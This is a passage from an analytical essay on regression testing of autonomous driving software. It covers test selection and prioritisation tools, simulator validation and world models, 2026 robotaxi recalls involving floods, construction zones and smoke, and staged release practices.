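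Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, added data on how the car drove, such as its speed and steering. Using 6,122 tests, half of which had made a car leave its lane, they found that classifiers predicted the results best from road and driving data together. The driving data become available only during or after a run. An engineer could use data from the old version's run for a regression test, but those data would describe the old version's driving.

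### Competitions between test-choosing tools

In 2025, five tools competed to select tests that would fail. Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) report in *ICST Tool Competition 2025* that the organisers used 32,580 lane-keeping tests that had already been run in a simulator, divided into 36 suites. Each tool could learn from 80% of a suite and then chose tests from the remaining 20%. On average, 80% of the tests selected by the winner, ITS4SDC, failed, and it needed 65 seconds of simulation per failure found. The figures for random selection were 38% and 156 seconds. ITS4SDC uses an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences (*An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, 2025).

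The organisers didn't report how many failures each tool missed, but their averages allow a rough estimate. A suite had about 181 tests, and if 38% of them failed, there were about 69 failures to find. ITS4SDC selected 68 tests and found about 55 of those failures, or 80%. DRVN, another entrant, selected only 14 tests on average. Of these, 74% failed, nearly as high a share as for ITS4SDC, but that amounts to only about 10 failures, so DRVN missed about 59.

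In 2026, the task changed from selecting tests to ordering them. Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026), in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, give these results for the four entrants:

| Tool | Mean APFD | Suites it could order |
|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 100% |
| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 14.5% |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 100% |
| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 100% |
| Random order | 0.50 | not reported |

The scores count only the suites a tool managed to order, so EagleSemble's 0.78 describes about one suite in seven. A related contest at another conference had the same problem. Its only entrant, ITEP4SDC, predicts each road's failure probability from its curvature, angle and length, then ranks the roads by that probability (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026, *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*). It scored 0.79 on the suites it could order, but Aryan and colleagues found that it failed on 35,659 of 41,600.

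RoadFury's score is remarkably high. If 38% of the tests failed, as in 2025, even a perfect order would score only about 0.81. The tests came from SensoDat, a public dataset, so developers could have trained their tools on the same tests that the organisers later used. That might explain the score, but the competition report doesn't say whether anyone did this.

In all three contests, the cars drove on roads without obstacles or changing weather, both of which the organisers plan to add. None compared a driving program before and after an update, so the scores measure how well a tool recognises difficult roads, which is only part of finding regressions.

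### Cutting a recording down to its different scenes

Recorded drives contain a lot of repetition, such as ten minutes in the same motorway lane. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes STRaP, a tool that shortens such recordings before engineers replay them to a new version of the software.

The modules of an ADS publish messages at different rates, for example every 0.1 and every 0.15 seconds. STRaP aligns the messages and fills gaps with the previous message, so that each moment has a complete set. It then converts each moment into a list of numbers showing which objects are present and what properties they have, such as a round, red traffic light. If engineers have changed only one module, STRaP keeps the features connected to that module, plus stop signs, intersections and crosswalks.

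Perception sometimes reports an object for only an instant, so STRaP first replaces each list with the most common one among its neighbours. It then groups consecutive moments with the same list into segments. It keeps the first 45 moments of each segment, about three seconds, and deletes segments whose list has already appeared. When engineers replay a segment, STRaP starts one second early to bring the software into the right state.

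To order the remaining segments, STRaP gives each feature a weight equal to the total number of moments divided by the number in which the feature occurs. In a recording of 1,000 moments, a traffic light that appears in 500 has a weight of 2, and a pedestrian who appears in 50 has a weight of 20. A segment that contains both has a score of 22, so it runs before one with only the traffic light, which has a score of 2. The tool rescales the weights to add up to 1, which doesn't affect the order.

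Deng and colleagues tested STRaP on Apollo 5.0 with recordings of simulated drives, which lasted 73 to 96 seconds and covered three maps. They added faults to Apollo's code, for instance by changing a constant or reversing a condition. STRaP shortened the recordings by 34% to 77%, and they still revealed 98.8% of the faults on average. Its ordering had an average APFD, a measure of how early faults are found, of 0.61. This was 22% higher than for a random order and 39% higher than for an order based on how often each segment used the changed code.

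These faults were differences in output, not necessarily bad driving. Even with unchanged code, the output differed between replays at up to 10% of moments, so the researchers counted a fault only if more than 10% differed. STRaP missed six faults in traffic light detection on one map. The researchers suspected that these faults came from very brief errors in locating vertical traffic lights, in parts of the recording that STRaP had cut.

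Their version of STRaP also records which objects are present, but not where they are. A pedestrian 10 metres ahead and one 50 metres ahead can produce the same list, and the tool deletes whichever segment comes second. The deleted segment might be the only one in which the car has to brake hard. Adding distance to the list would prevent this, but fewer segments would be identical, so the recording would be longer.

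### Does a narrow pass predict a failure?

Engineers can also use the old version's results to decide what to rerun. If the old version stayed only 1 metre above the minimum following distance in a test, a small change could make the new version fail it. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called CRISP based on this idea. CRISP runs the tests in order of robustness, the margin by which the old version met the requirement, starting with the smallest.

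The researchers, some of whom work at General Motors, tested CRISP on simulated adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. They combined seven vehicles with 22 driving scenarios, including 12 copies of real roads, to make 224 tests. The car had to stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead in the cruise control tests, and within 1 metre of the centre of its lane in the lane keeping tests. All 224 tests passed before the updates.

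They then made five updates, one at a time, and compared CRISP with two other orders. One was random, with its score averaged over five attempts. The other, AP-DISC, starts with tests whose output signals have short, abrupt peaks. The table gives the APFD of each order. The last column gives the APFD of a perfect order, which follows from the number of failing tests.

| Update | Failing tests | CRISP | AP-DISC | Random | Perfect |
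|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cruise control can use only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 2. Cruise control follows at 10 metres instead of 20 and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 3. Lane keeping can use only 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 4. Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
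| 5. Lane keeping receives only 10% of the road's curvature | 7 of 91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

CRISP averaged 0.74, AP-DISC 0.69 and random order 0.49. CRISP leads AP-DISC only because of update 2, without which AP-DISC would be slightly ahead, 0.74 to 0.73. AP-DISC also reached the first failing test sooner, after 1.6 tests on average, compared with 3.0 for CRISP and 5.3 for random order.

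Bombarda and colleagues consider update 2 too disruptive for the old margins to predict much, because CRISP needed nine tests to reach the first failure and random order needed only 2.8. The random result was partly luck, since with 23 failures among 133 tests, a random order reaches the first one after 5.6 tests on average. CRISP did much better than both other orders over the whole list, so the margins were misleading at the top of the list but informative further down.

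A narrow pass predicts a failure when an update reduces all the margins by similar amounts. If every car ends up 5 metres closer to the vehicle ahead, the tests that fail are exactly those that had passed by less than 5 metres. The prediction breaks down when the update affects tests differently. Here are two invented tests in which weaker brakes reverse the order:

| Test | Margin before | Loss from weaker brakes | Margin after |
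|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lorry at constant speed | 2 m | 0 m | 2 m |
| The vehicle ahead brakes hard | 8 m | 12 m | −4 m |

CRISP would run the first test before the second, although only the second fails. A change in the car's decisions can be even harder to predict. A car that waits behind a school bus until the stop arm retracts passes the test with no sign of trouble, but an update can still make it drive on early.

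### What CRISP saves by leaving tests out

CRISP can also skip tests when the vehicles' margins are similar. For each scenario, it subtracts the smallest of the seven vehicles' margins from the largest. If the difference is no more than a chosen threshold, it runs only the vehicle with the smallest margin and assumes that the others would give the same result. In a scenario copied from the Pacific Coast Highway, the margins differed by at most 0.94, so with a threshold of 5, CRISP runs only the pickup truck.

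A higher threshold saves more time and misses more failures. These are the results at the highest threshold:

| Update | Time for all relevant tests | Time saved | Failing tests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 hours | 4.0 hours | 7 of 46 |
| 2 | 14.9 hours | 4.0 hours | 1 of 23 |
| 3 | 9.5 hours | 2.9 hours | 6 of 33 |
| 4 | 9.5 hours | 2.9 hours | 17 of 25 |
| 5 | 9.5 hours | 2.9 hours | 0 of 7 |

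On average, CRISP found 78.8% of the failing tests and saved 3.3 hours out of 11.7, or 28%. Each update affected only cruise control or only lane keeping, so Bombarda and colleagues compared CRISP with rerunning all the tests for that function. They put the running time of the full set of 224 tests at 59 hours.

The reported times are hard to reconcile. The cruise control and lane keeping tests add up to 24 hours, not the reported 59. At the highest threshold, CRISP runs one vehicle out of seven in every scenario, and the researchers say all tests take about the same time, so it should have saved about 86% of the time instead of the reported 28%. The researchers explain neither discrepancy, so the share of failures found is more reliable than the hours saved.

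"Found" is also defined generously. If the pickup truck fails a scenario, the failures of all other vehicles that would have failed it count as found too, although CRISP hasn't run them. An engineer would still have to test those vehicles to learn which ones have the problem.

Update 4 shows how the shortcut can fail. The vehicles had similar margins before the update but reacted differently to the shorter planning horizon, so one vehicle no longer represented the rest. For the two cruise control updates, the engineers could still find every failing test with thresholds below 5 metres, but they knew this only because they had run all the tests. With a new kind of update, they would have to choose the threshold without knowing how many failures they would miss.

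All five updates were also severe. A developer is unlikely to cut the available braking force to 10%, and an ordinary update would probably cause fewer failures and smaller, less uniform changes in the margins. Bombarda and colleagues suggest combining CRISP's margins with signals like those AP-DISC uses. Another combined method, listed by the software engineering conference SANER (2026), groups similar roads, keeps representatives and ranks them by geometry, driving difficulty and past failures.

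### Turning one failure into a family of tests

A repair may work only for the exact scenario that revealed the failure, so keeping that scenario as a regression test may not be enough. A car that no longer hits a van parked at one spot in the rain might still hit one parked 2 metres further on. A set of related scenarios tests the repair more thoroughly.

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates such families. The tool starts with a scenario in which the ADS failed, the recorded movements and the type of violation. A language model generates a possible explanation, which the tool turns into a pattern. One pattern might be that another vehicle partly blocks the route, and the car enters the area of conflict and doesn't slow down before the collision.

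The language model then suggests changes to the weather, route or other road users that should leave this pattern intact. A separate program with fixed rules converts the suggestions into coordinates and other values. It also checks the scenario file, the starting positions and whether the car can complete the route. The ADS then drives the scenario in a simulator, and people examine the video and data to decide whether the new failure has the same cause. If it doesn't, their findings go into the next request to the language model.

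Human review is necessary because another violation may have a different cause from the original. In one case, the car originally collided with a vehicle on its route. A language model given only the type of violation produced a scenario in which the car ran a red light instead.

Cao and colleagues started with 30 failures of Autoware that the fuzzer DriveFuzz had found in CARLA. They used six language models to generate 180 scenarios with their method and another 180 with a plain request that left out the pattern. Two doctoral students took part in the review:

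| | Bug2Scenario | Plain language model |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly the same cause | 65 | 53 |
| Partly the same, or unclear | 34 | 27 |
| Not the same cause | 81 | 100 |

The difference between 65 and 53 could be chance (*p* = 0.10). Adding the partial and unclear cases gives 99 against 80, which is stronger evidence of an improvement (*p* = 0.01), though the claim it supports is weaker because it includes those cases. Of the 180 scenarios from Bug2Scenario, 94 led to some violation, so counting violations alone would overstate the number of usable tests by almost half.

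The method worked best for simple failures. When the original run had one type of violation, 62.5% of the new scenarios clearly kept the cause of the failure, compared with 5.6% when it had three types. For nine original failures, none of the six models produced a clear success at first. Two more rounds with feedback solved three of these, and another two rounds solved none of the rest.

Scenarios that don't fail can be useful too, because they show where the failures stop. If the car hits a vehicle parked 20 metres past a junction but stops for one at 30 metres, an engineer knows which distances to test after the repair. But Cao and colleagues tested only one version of Autoware, and they haven't yet shown that a family of scenarios catches an incomplete repair or a later regression that the original scenario would miss.

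### What does a missed failure cost?

A fault can still be caught when a failing test is skipped, as long as another test reveals it. For update 4, CRISP missed 17 failing tests but found eight others, which would have been enough to stop the update. It found at least one failing test for each of the five updates. Skipping a test is more serious when no other test would have revealed the fault. A release often contains several changes, and ten failures caused by one change won't alert an engineer to a fault in another that only a skipped school bus scenario would have revealed.

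Skipping a test makes economic sense if

cost of the test > *p* × cost of the missed fault,

where *p* is the probability that this test alone would reveal the fault. Suppose a missed fault costs 5 million dollars in repairs, lost service and claims. If a simulation costs 10 cents, skipping it pays only if *p* is below one in 50 million. If a test on a track costs 5,000 dollars, the limit is one in 1,000. The amounts are invented, but they show why selection is easier to justify for tests on tracks or physical rigs than for cheap simulations. Injuries make the cost of a missed fault higher, and no formula settles how to price them.

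There is even less reason to skip simulations when enough machines can run them in parallel. Ordering the tests is still useful when machines are scarce, because an engineer can stop at the first serious failure, fix it and start again. Running only selected tests can give a quick answer during daily development, if the full set runs before the update reaches any customer.

Developers can check a selection method by also running a random sample of the tests it skips. If the method skips 9,000 tests and a random 300 of them all pass, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the skipped tests would fail. That could still be as many as 90 failures, so a small sample can reveal a poor method but can't show that a method misses no failures.

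### Can developers tune the software to the tests?

Reusing scenarios makes versions easy to compare, but each reuse gives developers another chance to adapt the software to those scenarios. They might retrain a network on scenarios it failed, or adjust a braking threshold until a particular test passes. The software then does better on the tests than in other situations, which engineers call overfitting.

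Test results can make software look better than it is even if nobody looks at individual tests. Suppose a team trains ten candidate versions that would each fail in 3.5% of all situations, and tests them on the same 1,000 scenarios. The measured failure rates will vary by chance, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. If the candidates' failures are independent, the best of the ten will show a failure rate of about 2.6% on average. The team chooses that version and believes it has improved the software, but on new scenarios the rate goes back to 3.5%. Real candidates tend to fail in many of the same scenarios, which makes the effect smaller.

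If a test selection tool keeps choosing the same difficult roads, developers will concentrate on those, and a regression on a supposedly easy road can go unnoticed for many releases. Retraining the tool doesn't help much if its new data come only from the tests it chose.

In 2026, the competition organisers replaced the 36 fixed suites with suites drawn at random from the whole dataset, because the fixed ones had become predictable. Developers can no longer prepare a tool for a particular suite, but the tool can still learn the individual tests if they have access to the data.

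A developer can keep the fixed collection for known bugs and, for each release, add new random scenarios that the engineers who train and adjust the software haven't seen. Both the old and new versions should drive the new scenarios, since a fresh set may happen to be harder than the last one. If the new version fails 1% fewer of the fixed scenarios than the old version but just as many of the new ones, the improvement probably applies only to the fixed tests. Once engineers have used the new scenarios to correct the software, those scenarios belong in the fixed collection, and the next release needs another set.

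## How far can a pass in simulation be trusted?

Fresh scenarios for each release make it harder to tune the software to the tests, but a pass in simulation can still mislead for two reasons. The simulated rain, tyres or pedestrians may differ from real ones, a problem called the reality gap. Even an accurate simulation may leave out conditions the car later meets on the road, such as a flood or smoke, because nobody thought to include them. Making the simulator more realistic reduces the reality gap but doesn't add the missing conditions.

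### Results that don't carry over to the road

Suppose a simulator gives a dry road a friction coefficient of 0.8, but the real value is 0.7. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to start braking stops in 19.2 metres in the simulator and 21.0 metres on the road. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the software passes the test, but the real car would hit them. If the real value is 0.9 instead, the real car stops in 17.9 metres, so a car would hit a pedestrian 18.5 metres ahead in the simulator but not on the road.

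*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls a misleading pass "false confidence" and a failure that occurs only in the simulator a "false alarm". False confidence is more dangerous, but false alarms waste engineers' time on faults the software doesn't have.

A review of 235 studies divides a test into six parts where simulation can differ from reality: the road and its conditions, the other road users, the sensor data, the car's estimate of its own position, the steering and brakes, and the computer that runs the driving software. Nearly all the studies (94%) measure or validate something, but only 61, about a quarter, report more than one kind of measurement, such as both how closely the images match and how the car drives. A study that measures only images can show that simulated rain looks more like real rain, but not that more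 tests now give the right result.

Comparing an old version with a new one in the same simulator avoids some of the problems caused by simulator errors. If the simulated tyres grip too well, both versions benefit, and the one that brakes later still does worse. But if simulated pedestrians stand out more clearly in the dark than real ones do, both versions may detect them in every run, even when the update has made the software worse at detecting real people at night.

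### Checking a simulator against real drives

To validate a simulator, engineers run the same test with a real car on a track and with a simulated car. They record the positions of everything in the real scene, rebuild the scene in the simulator and run the same driving software in it. If the results differ, they compare the parts separately. They check the vehicle physics by sending the same steering and braking commands to both cars, and the simulated sensors by giving the same detector a real and a simulated image of one scene.

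Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small indoor car that carried a camera and a depth sensor. A motion-capture system measured its position 100 times a second. The researchers built a digital copy of the car and its tracks, using photographs of the real floor, and ran matched tests in four ways:

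| Kind of test | Sensor data | The car's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with simulated objects added | Real |
| Real test | Real | Real |

The real car moves in both the vehicle-in-the-loop test and the real test, so a difference between their results should come from the sensor data. A difference between the simulation and vehicle-in-the-loop results should come from the car's movement.

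The researchers tested how well an end-to-end system and a modular one kept to a lane and avoided obstacles. Differences in sensor data changed the driving more than differences in movement did. Pure simulation showed less variation than the real car. The researchers report that only mixed reality reproduced the real system's failures.

That ranking may not hold for a robotaxi. The tracks fitted into a room, the obstacles stood still, and there was no wet asphalt, where a full-size car's tyres and brakes matter much more. The researchers also ran the driving software on a workstation in every test to keep the delays similar. This made the comparison cleaner but left out the onboard computer, which is where Tesla's false braking began, when a chip woke from sleep.

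The number of simulated scenarios repeated with a real car limits how far a pass in simulation can be trusted. Suppose engineers pick 60 scenarios at random from those the software passed in simulation, stage them on a track, and the car passes all 60. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the simulated passes would be failures on the track. Three million simulated runs without a failure would show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate in the simulator is below one in a million, but they wouldn't lower the 5% figure, because that comes from the 60 track drives.

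Engineers can learn more from each drive by comparing measured quantities, such as stopping distances, instead of passes and failures. The drives also have to include the conditions in question, since 60 drives on dry roads provide no evidence about driving in rain.

### Do different simulators agree?

Real drives that match simulated ones are slow and expensive, so researchers often compare simulators with each other instead. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* gives the example of a 70-metre road with three curves, where a lane-keeping network stays in its lane in the simulator Udacity but leaves it in two others, BeamNG and Donkey.

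The researchers' tool, MultiSim, tests the car on each generated road in two simulators. Its search favours roads on which the car strays far from the centre of the lane in both, and by similar distances. To check the failures it found, the researchers reran a sample of them five times each in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car left its lane every time.

On average across three lane-keeping networks, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for a search in one simulator. Digital siblings, an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the tests, reached 65%. Part of MultiSim's lead over the single-simulator search comes from the design of the experiment: to count as valid, a failure found in one simulator had to recur in both of the others, while a MultiSim failure had already occurred in two of the three.

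These averages combine very different results. When BeamNG was paired with Donkey, 99% of the failures found were valid for one network and 25% for another, so a pair that suits one driving system may not suit another. For one network, pairs took longer than single simulators to find a first valid failure, needing 35% to 56% of the search time rather than 22% to 26%. For another, the pairs were faster. The searches took about 1,395 hours of computing in total, even though the cars only had to keep to a lane in sunny weather.

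Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with a real car. The Udacity and Donkey simulators both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they may share errors. If one simulator is more accurate than the other, keeping only the failures that appear in both will also discard real faults that appear only in the better one. The method is good at removing false alarms, but it can't reveal a danger that every simulator leaves out.

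*SimFusion* pairs a simple simulator with a detailed one. In the tests of Autoware Mini, a smaller relative of Autoware, the simple simulator gives the software the true positions of all obstacles and uses basic formulas for the car's movement. The detailed one, CARLA, simulates lidar and vehicle physics. A second pair was used to test FrenetiX, a motion planner for a research vehicle. The simple simulators were 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones.

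The two simulators gave the same verdict on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When at least one reported a failure, the other agreed only about 7% of the time for Autoware Mini and 4% for FrenetiX. According to the paper's text, the simple simulator missed failures more often than it reported false ones, but the opposite follows from the paper's precision and recall figures.

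SimFusion uses these disagreements to choose a simulator for each test. A classifier, trained on scenarios that both simulators have run, predicts from a scenario's parameters whether they will agree. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, the test runs only in the simple simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the detailed one. In three-hour searches with a crossing pedestrian, SimFusion found an average of 247 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. A search in the detailed simulator alone found 76, and one in the simple simulator alone found 17. Across all the experiments, SimFusion needed 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator than the search that used only that simulator.

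Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. When that time is divided among six searches, the average time per failure rises from 44 to 62 seconds. A developer might have to collect new data after an update, because the scenarios in which the simulators give different results could change with the new version.

The shortcut also misses failures. When the researchers reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed in the detailed one. At that rate, the six pedestrian searches would have missed up to about 200 failures while finding 1,481. That is acceptable when looking for faults to fix, but it would not be when deciding whether to release a version, even though ordinary scenarios should produce fewer wrong passes than a search that concentrates on dangerous ones. The detailed simulator is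 also only a stand-in for real driving, which none of these tests involved.

### Simulators that learn from video

A world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will develop, can serve as a driving simulator. It generates sensor data step by step while the driving software reacts to that data. Engineers don't have to model a snowstorm by hand, because the network has learned from video what one looks like.

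In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's actions, place other road users, set traffic lights or describe a new scene in a text prompt. They can also send the car along a different route from the one in a recording, or turn a dashcam video into a simulation with lidar. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a raging fire and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

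Waymo calls the results hyper-realistic and claims that the model can simulate situations its fleet has never observed. Its announcement includes no measurement of how often the software drives the same way in a generated scene as in a real one, which would be hard to measure for a tornado. The lidar data are especially hard to judge because ordinary video contains none, so the network presumably has to infer what lidar would record from an elephant that no Waymo car has scanned.

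Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, also tests its driving software in a world model. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) shows 45-second generated videos from seven cameras. On a public dataset, it reports two standard scores, FID and FVD, which measure how real generated images and videos look by comparing their statistics with those of real ones.

A simulator also has to respond correctly to what the car does. Most recordings come from drivers who brake for pedestrians. If the tested software fails to brake, the network may still generate the view from a car that slows down, because that is what usually happened in the recordings. The pedestrian would then appear further away than they should, and the software might pass the test. Log replay has the same weakness, but engineers know that its images can't react to the car.

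Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that a world model is unreliable for actions that the recorded drivers rarely took. Faulty software is likely to take just such actions. They propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones before it:

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The generated video looks realistic and stays stable |
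| 1 | Different actions by the car lead to different outcomes |
| 2 | The outcomes are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of run, and the simulator refuses anything outside them |
| 3 | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure |
| 4 | Within the stated conditions, results in the simulator predict results on the road |

A pass would count as evidence of safety only at level 4. Oefinger and colleagues applied parts of levels 0 to 2 to two research models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with the better-looking video followed the car's actions less well. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that good video doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the car's actions well. Level 2 also requires detecting when a test has left the conditions that a world model learned, and there is no general method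 for doing this yet.

Simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene are easier to check, because engineers can compare the images with the recording. Waymo points out that such reconstructions break down when the simulated car drives too far from the recorded route. A model that generates the missing views avoids this problem, but engineers have no recording to check those views against.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports more encouraging measurements. It compared a planner's output on real camera frames with its output on the corresponding simulated images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed in 99.0% of frames. The simulated car makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so if the remaining 1% were spread evenly, about one decision a minute would differ. The comparison is also possible only for frames that a real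 camera recorded, and a closed-loop test soon includes views that no real camera recorded.

*WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for driving world models, makes a similar comparison between generated and real video. It also lets a planner drive through the generated world and treats a high driving score as confirmation that the world is realistic. I don't think that inference holds in general, because a planner will also score well in a world that is too easy.

 

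*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers on world models, warns that a model that scores well on recorded sequences can drift badly once a planner drives in it. Only 51 of the 200 papers list evaluation among their contributions.

### Conditions that nobody varied

Even a perfect simulator runs only the scenarios that somebody specified, and a random generator varies only the parameters it is given. Three recalls in 2026 involved conditions that are easy to leave out or simulate badly.

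None of the three recall reports describes the defect as a regression or explains how the company had tested the software, and all three leave the field for the cause blank. The reports therefore don't show whether the tests left out these conditions, made them too easy or used the wrong pass criteria.

**Flooded roads.** In its report to NHTSA on the April 2026 flood, Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for water the car had detected. The failure was therefore at least partly in how the car decided to respond, rather than in detecting the water.

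A test for this defect needs standing water of varying depth on the road, as well as rain. It also needs to require that the car stop or avoid the water. A test that checks only for collisions would pass a car that drives into deep water without hitting anything. A metamorphic relation that requires the car to go slower when there is more water would also pass this car, because it did slow down. In CARLA, puddles change the camera images but not the grip, so the simulated car would drive through the water and out the other side.

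Waymo had shown its generated flood two months earlier, so its engineers had evidently thought of floods. An outsider can't tell from this whether they had tested the software on a high-speed road with water across it.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain with weather-related controls and map changes. These took effect on the day of the incident, much sooner than new software could have. But they work only if Waymo can predict the flood, and a burst water main on a sunny day presumably wouldn't trigger the weather-related controls.

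The events behind Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones began in Phoenix. Once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo told NHTSA that it restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. It restricted freeway driving again after seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area in May.

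The label "construction zone" covers quite different tests here. In Phoenix, the car had to recognise a sign and take another route. In the Bay Area, it had to treat a row of cones as a boundary, possibly while avoiding another hazard. A generator that varies only the number and spacing of cones would never produce a closed ramp like the one in Phoenix.

Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance and to let remote assistance do more if a car enters one anyway. Slowing the car is useful because the software doesn't have to be certain that it is in a zone, but it could also make a car brake for a few stray cones on an open freeway. The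 regression tests should therefore include stray cones without any construction.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 Zoox robotaxis. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car came to a fire hidden by heavy smoke, where nobody had put out cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it as it reversed, and first responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries.

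The report doesn't specify what the car detected or when, but the hard braking suggests that it detected the danger late. Zoox describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. Its engineers had already given the software some ability to detect smoke, and the update improved it.

Simulated fog is a poor substitute for smoke. The usual formula gives the whole scene one density, so contrast fades gradually with distance. Smoke can gather in a dense plume, which no single density can reproduce. If a plume lets through 5% of the light, a fire engine just behind it keeps 5% of its contrast, while a parked car just in front of it stays sharp. A lidar pulse travelling to the fire engine and back crosses the plume twice, so only 0.25% of the normal echo returns.

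Zoox first strengthened its operational measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released the new software to all affected cars on 15 July. According to Zoox, this was the only event of its kind it had experienced, which leaves very little real-world evidence to check simulated smoke against.

### Emergency scenes as ordinary traffic

On 8 July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders in a letter to developers of driverless systems (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called the inability to handle such situations a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. He wrote that emergency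 scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" NHTSA would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* noted that NHTSA named no companies or specific incidents. The letter gives no rates either, so an outsider can't judge from it how common the problem is. Morrison's point about rarity is still sound, because a fleet drives enough miles to encounter rare events regularly. At the two million miles a week that Waymo drove in October 2025, a scene that occurs once in a million miles comes up about twice a week.

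His list of signals could also be a starting point for a test generator. If flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones can each be present or absent, there are 32 combinations, few enough to simulate each one in many variations. An engineer who assumes that every fire scene has cones would leave out eight of the 32, including the one that matches the Zoox incident, where the cones came only after the car had backed out.

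## How do developers decide that a version may be released?

Simulation leaves uncertainty about how a new version will behave on the road, and a test track can reproduce only a few of the situations a car will meet there. Developers therefore combine several kinds of test, release a version in steps, and make sure they can withdraw it. They largely decide for themselves how much evidence each step needs. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the industry has no consensus on how to determine that a system is ready.

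### From a code change to the whole fleet

Suppose an engineer retrains the pedestrian detector to spot people between parked vans sooner. A server builds the software and runs a small set of automatic tests. With 100 machines, 300 simulations of 20 seconds each take one minute, so developers can run them after every change. These tests catch crude errors, such as a program that crashes or a car that no longer stops at red lights.

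The developer then combines many engineers' changes into one candidate version and stops altering it. Engineers run the old version and the candidate through the full collection of scenarios and investigate whatever got worse. The candidate then drives a real car, first on a test track and later on public roads with a trained driver who can take over. Zoox, for example, runs retrofitted test cars with drivers as well as its driverless robotaxis, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). When a driver takes over, nobody sees what the software would have done next, so engineers have to reconstruct it in a simulator.

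A candidate can also run silently in a car that the current version is driving. It receives the live sensor data, but its commands don't reach the steering or brakes. A program records where the candidate would have acted differently. Silent running tests the candidate in conditions that nobody selected, but it needs spare computing power in the car and, like log replay, is of little use after the first disagreement.

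Running the candidate version silently alongside the old one might have revealed the fault that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses, since the old version would have waited while the candidate planned to move. Waymo's cars were cited about once per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a week of silent running on a fleet that drives two million miles a week would have had about a 74% chance of including such a case, and a week on a tenth of the fleet would have had a 12% chance. Engineers would still have had to notice the case among many harmless differences between the two versions.

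Finally, the developer releases the version to a few vehicles and watches them before adding more. This limits the harm from a rare fault, but it may not reveal the fault. Suppose a fault appears once per million miles, the fleet drives two million miles a week, and the developer needs six weeks to discover and repair the fault. If every car had the new version, the fault would appear about 12 times in those six weeks. If only 5% of the fleet had the new version, the expected number would be 0.6. But there would be a 55% chance that the fault didn't appear in that time, and the developer would then install the faulty version on the other cars.

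If monitoring reveals a serious fault, the developer can restore the earlier version, as Tesla did on some cars in 2021. This works only while the earlier version is still compatible with the current maps and hardware, and it brings back any faults that the new version had fixed.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

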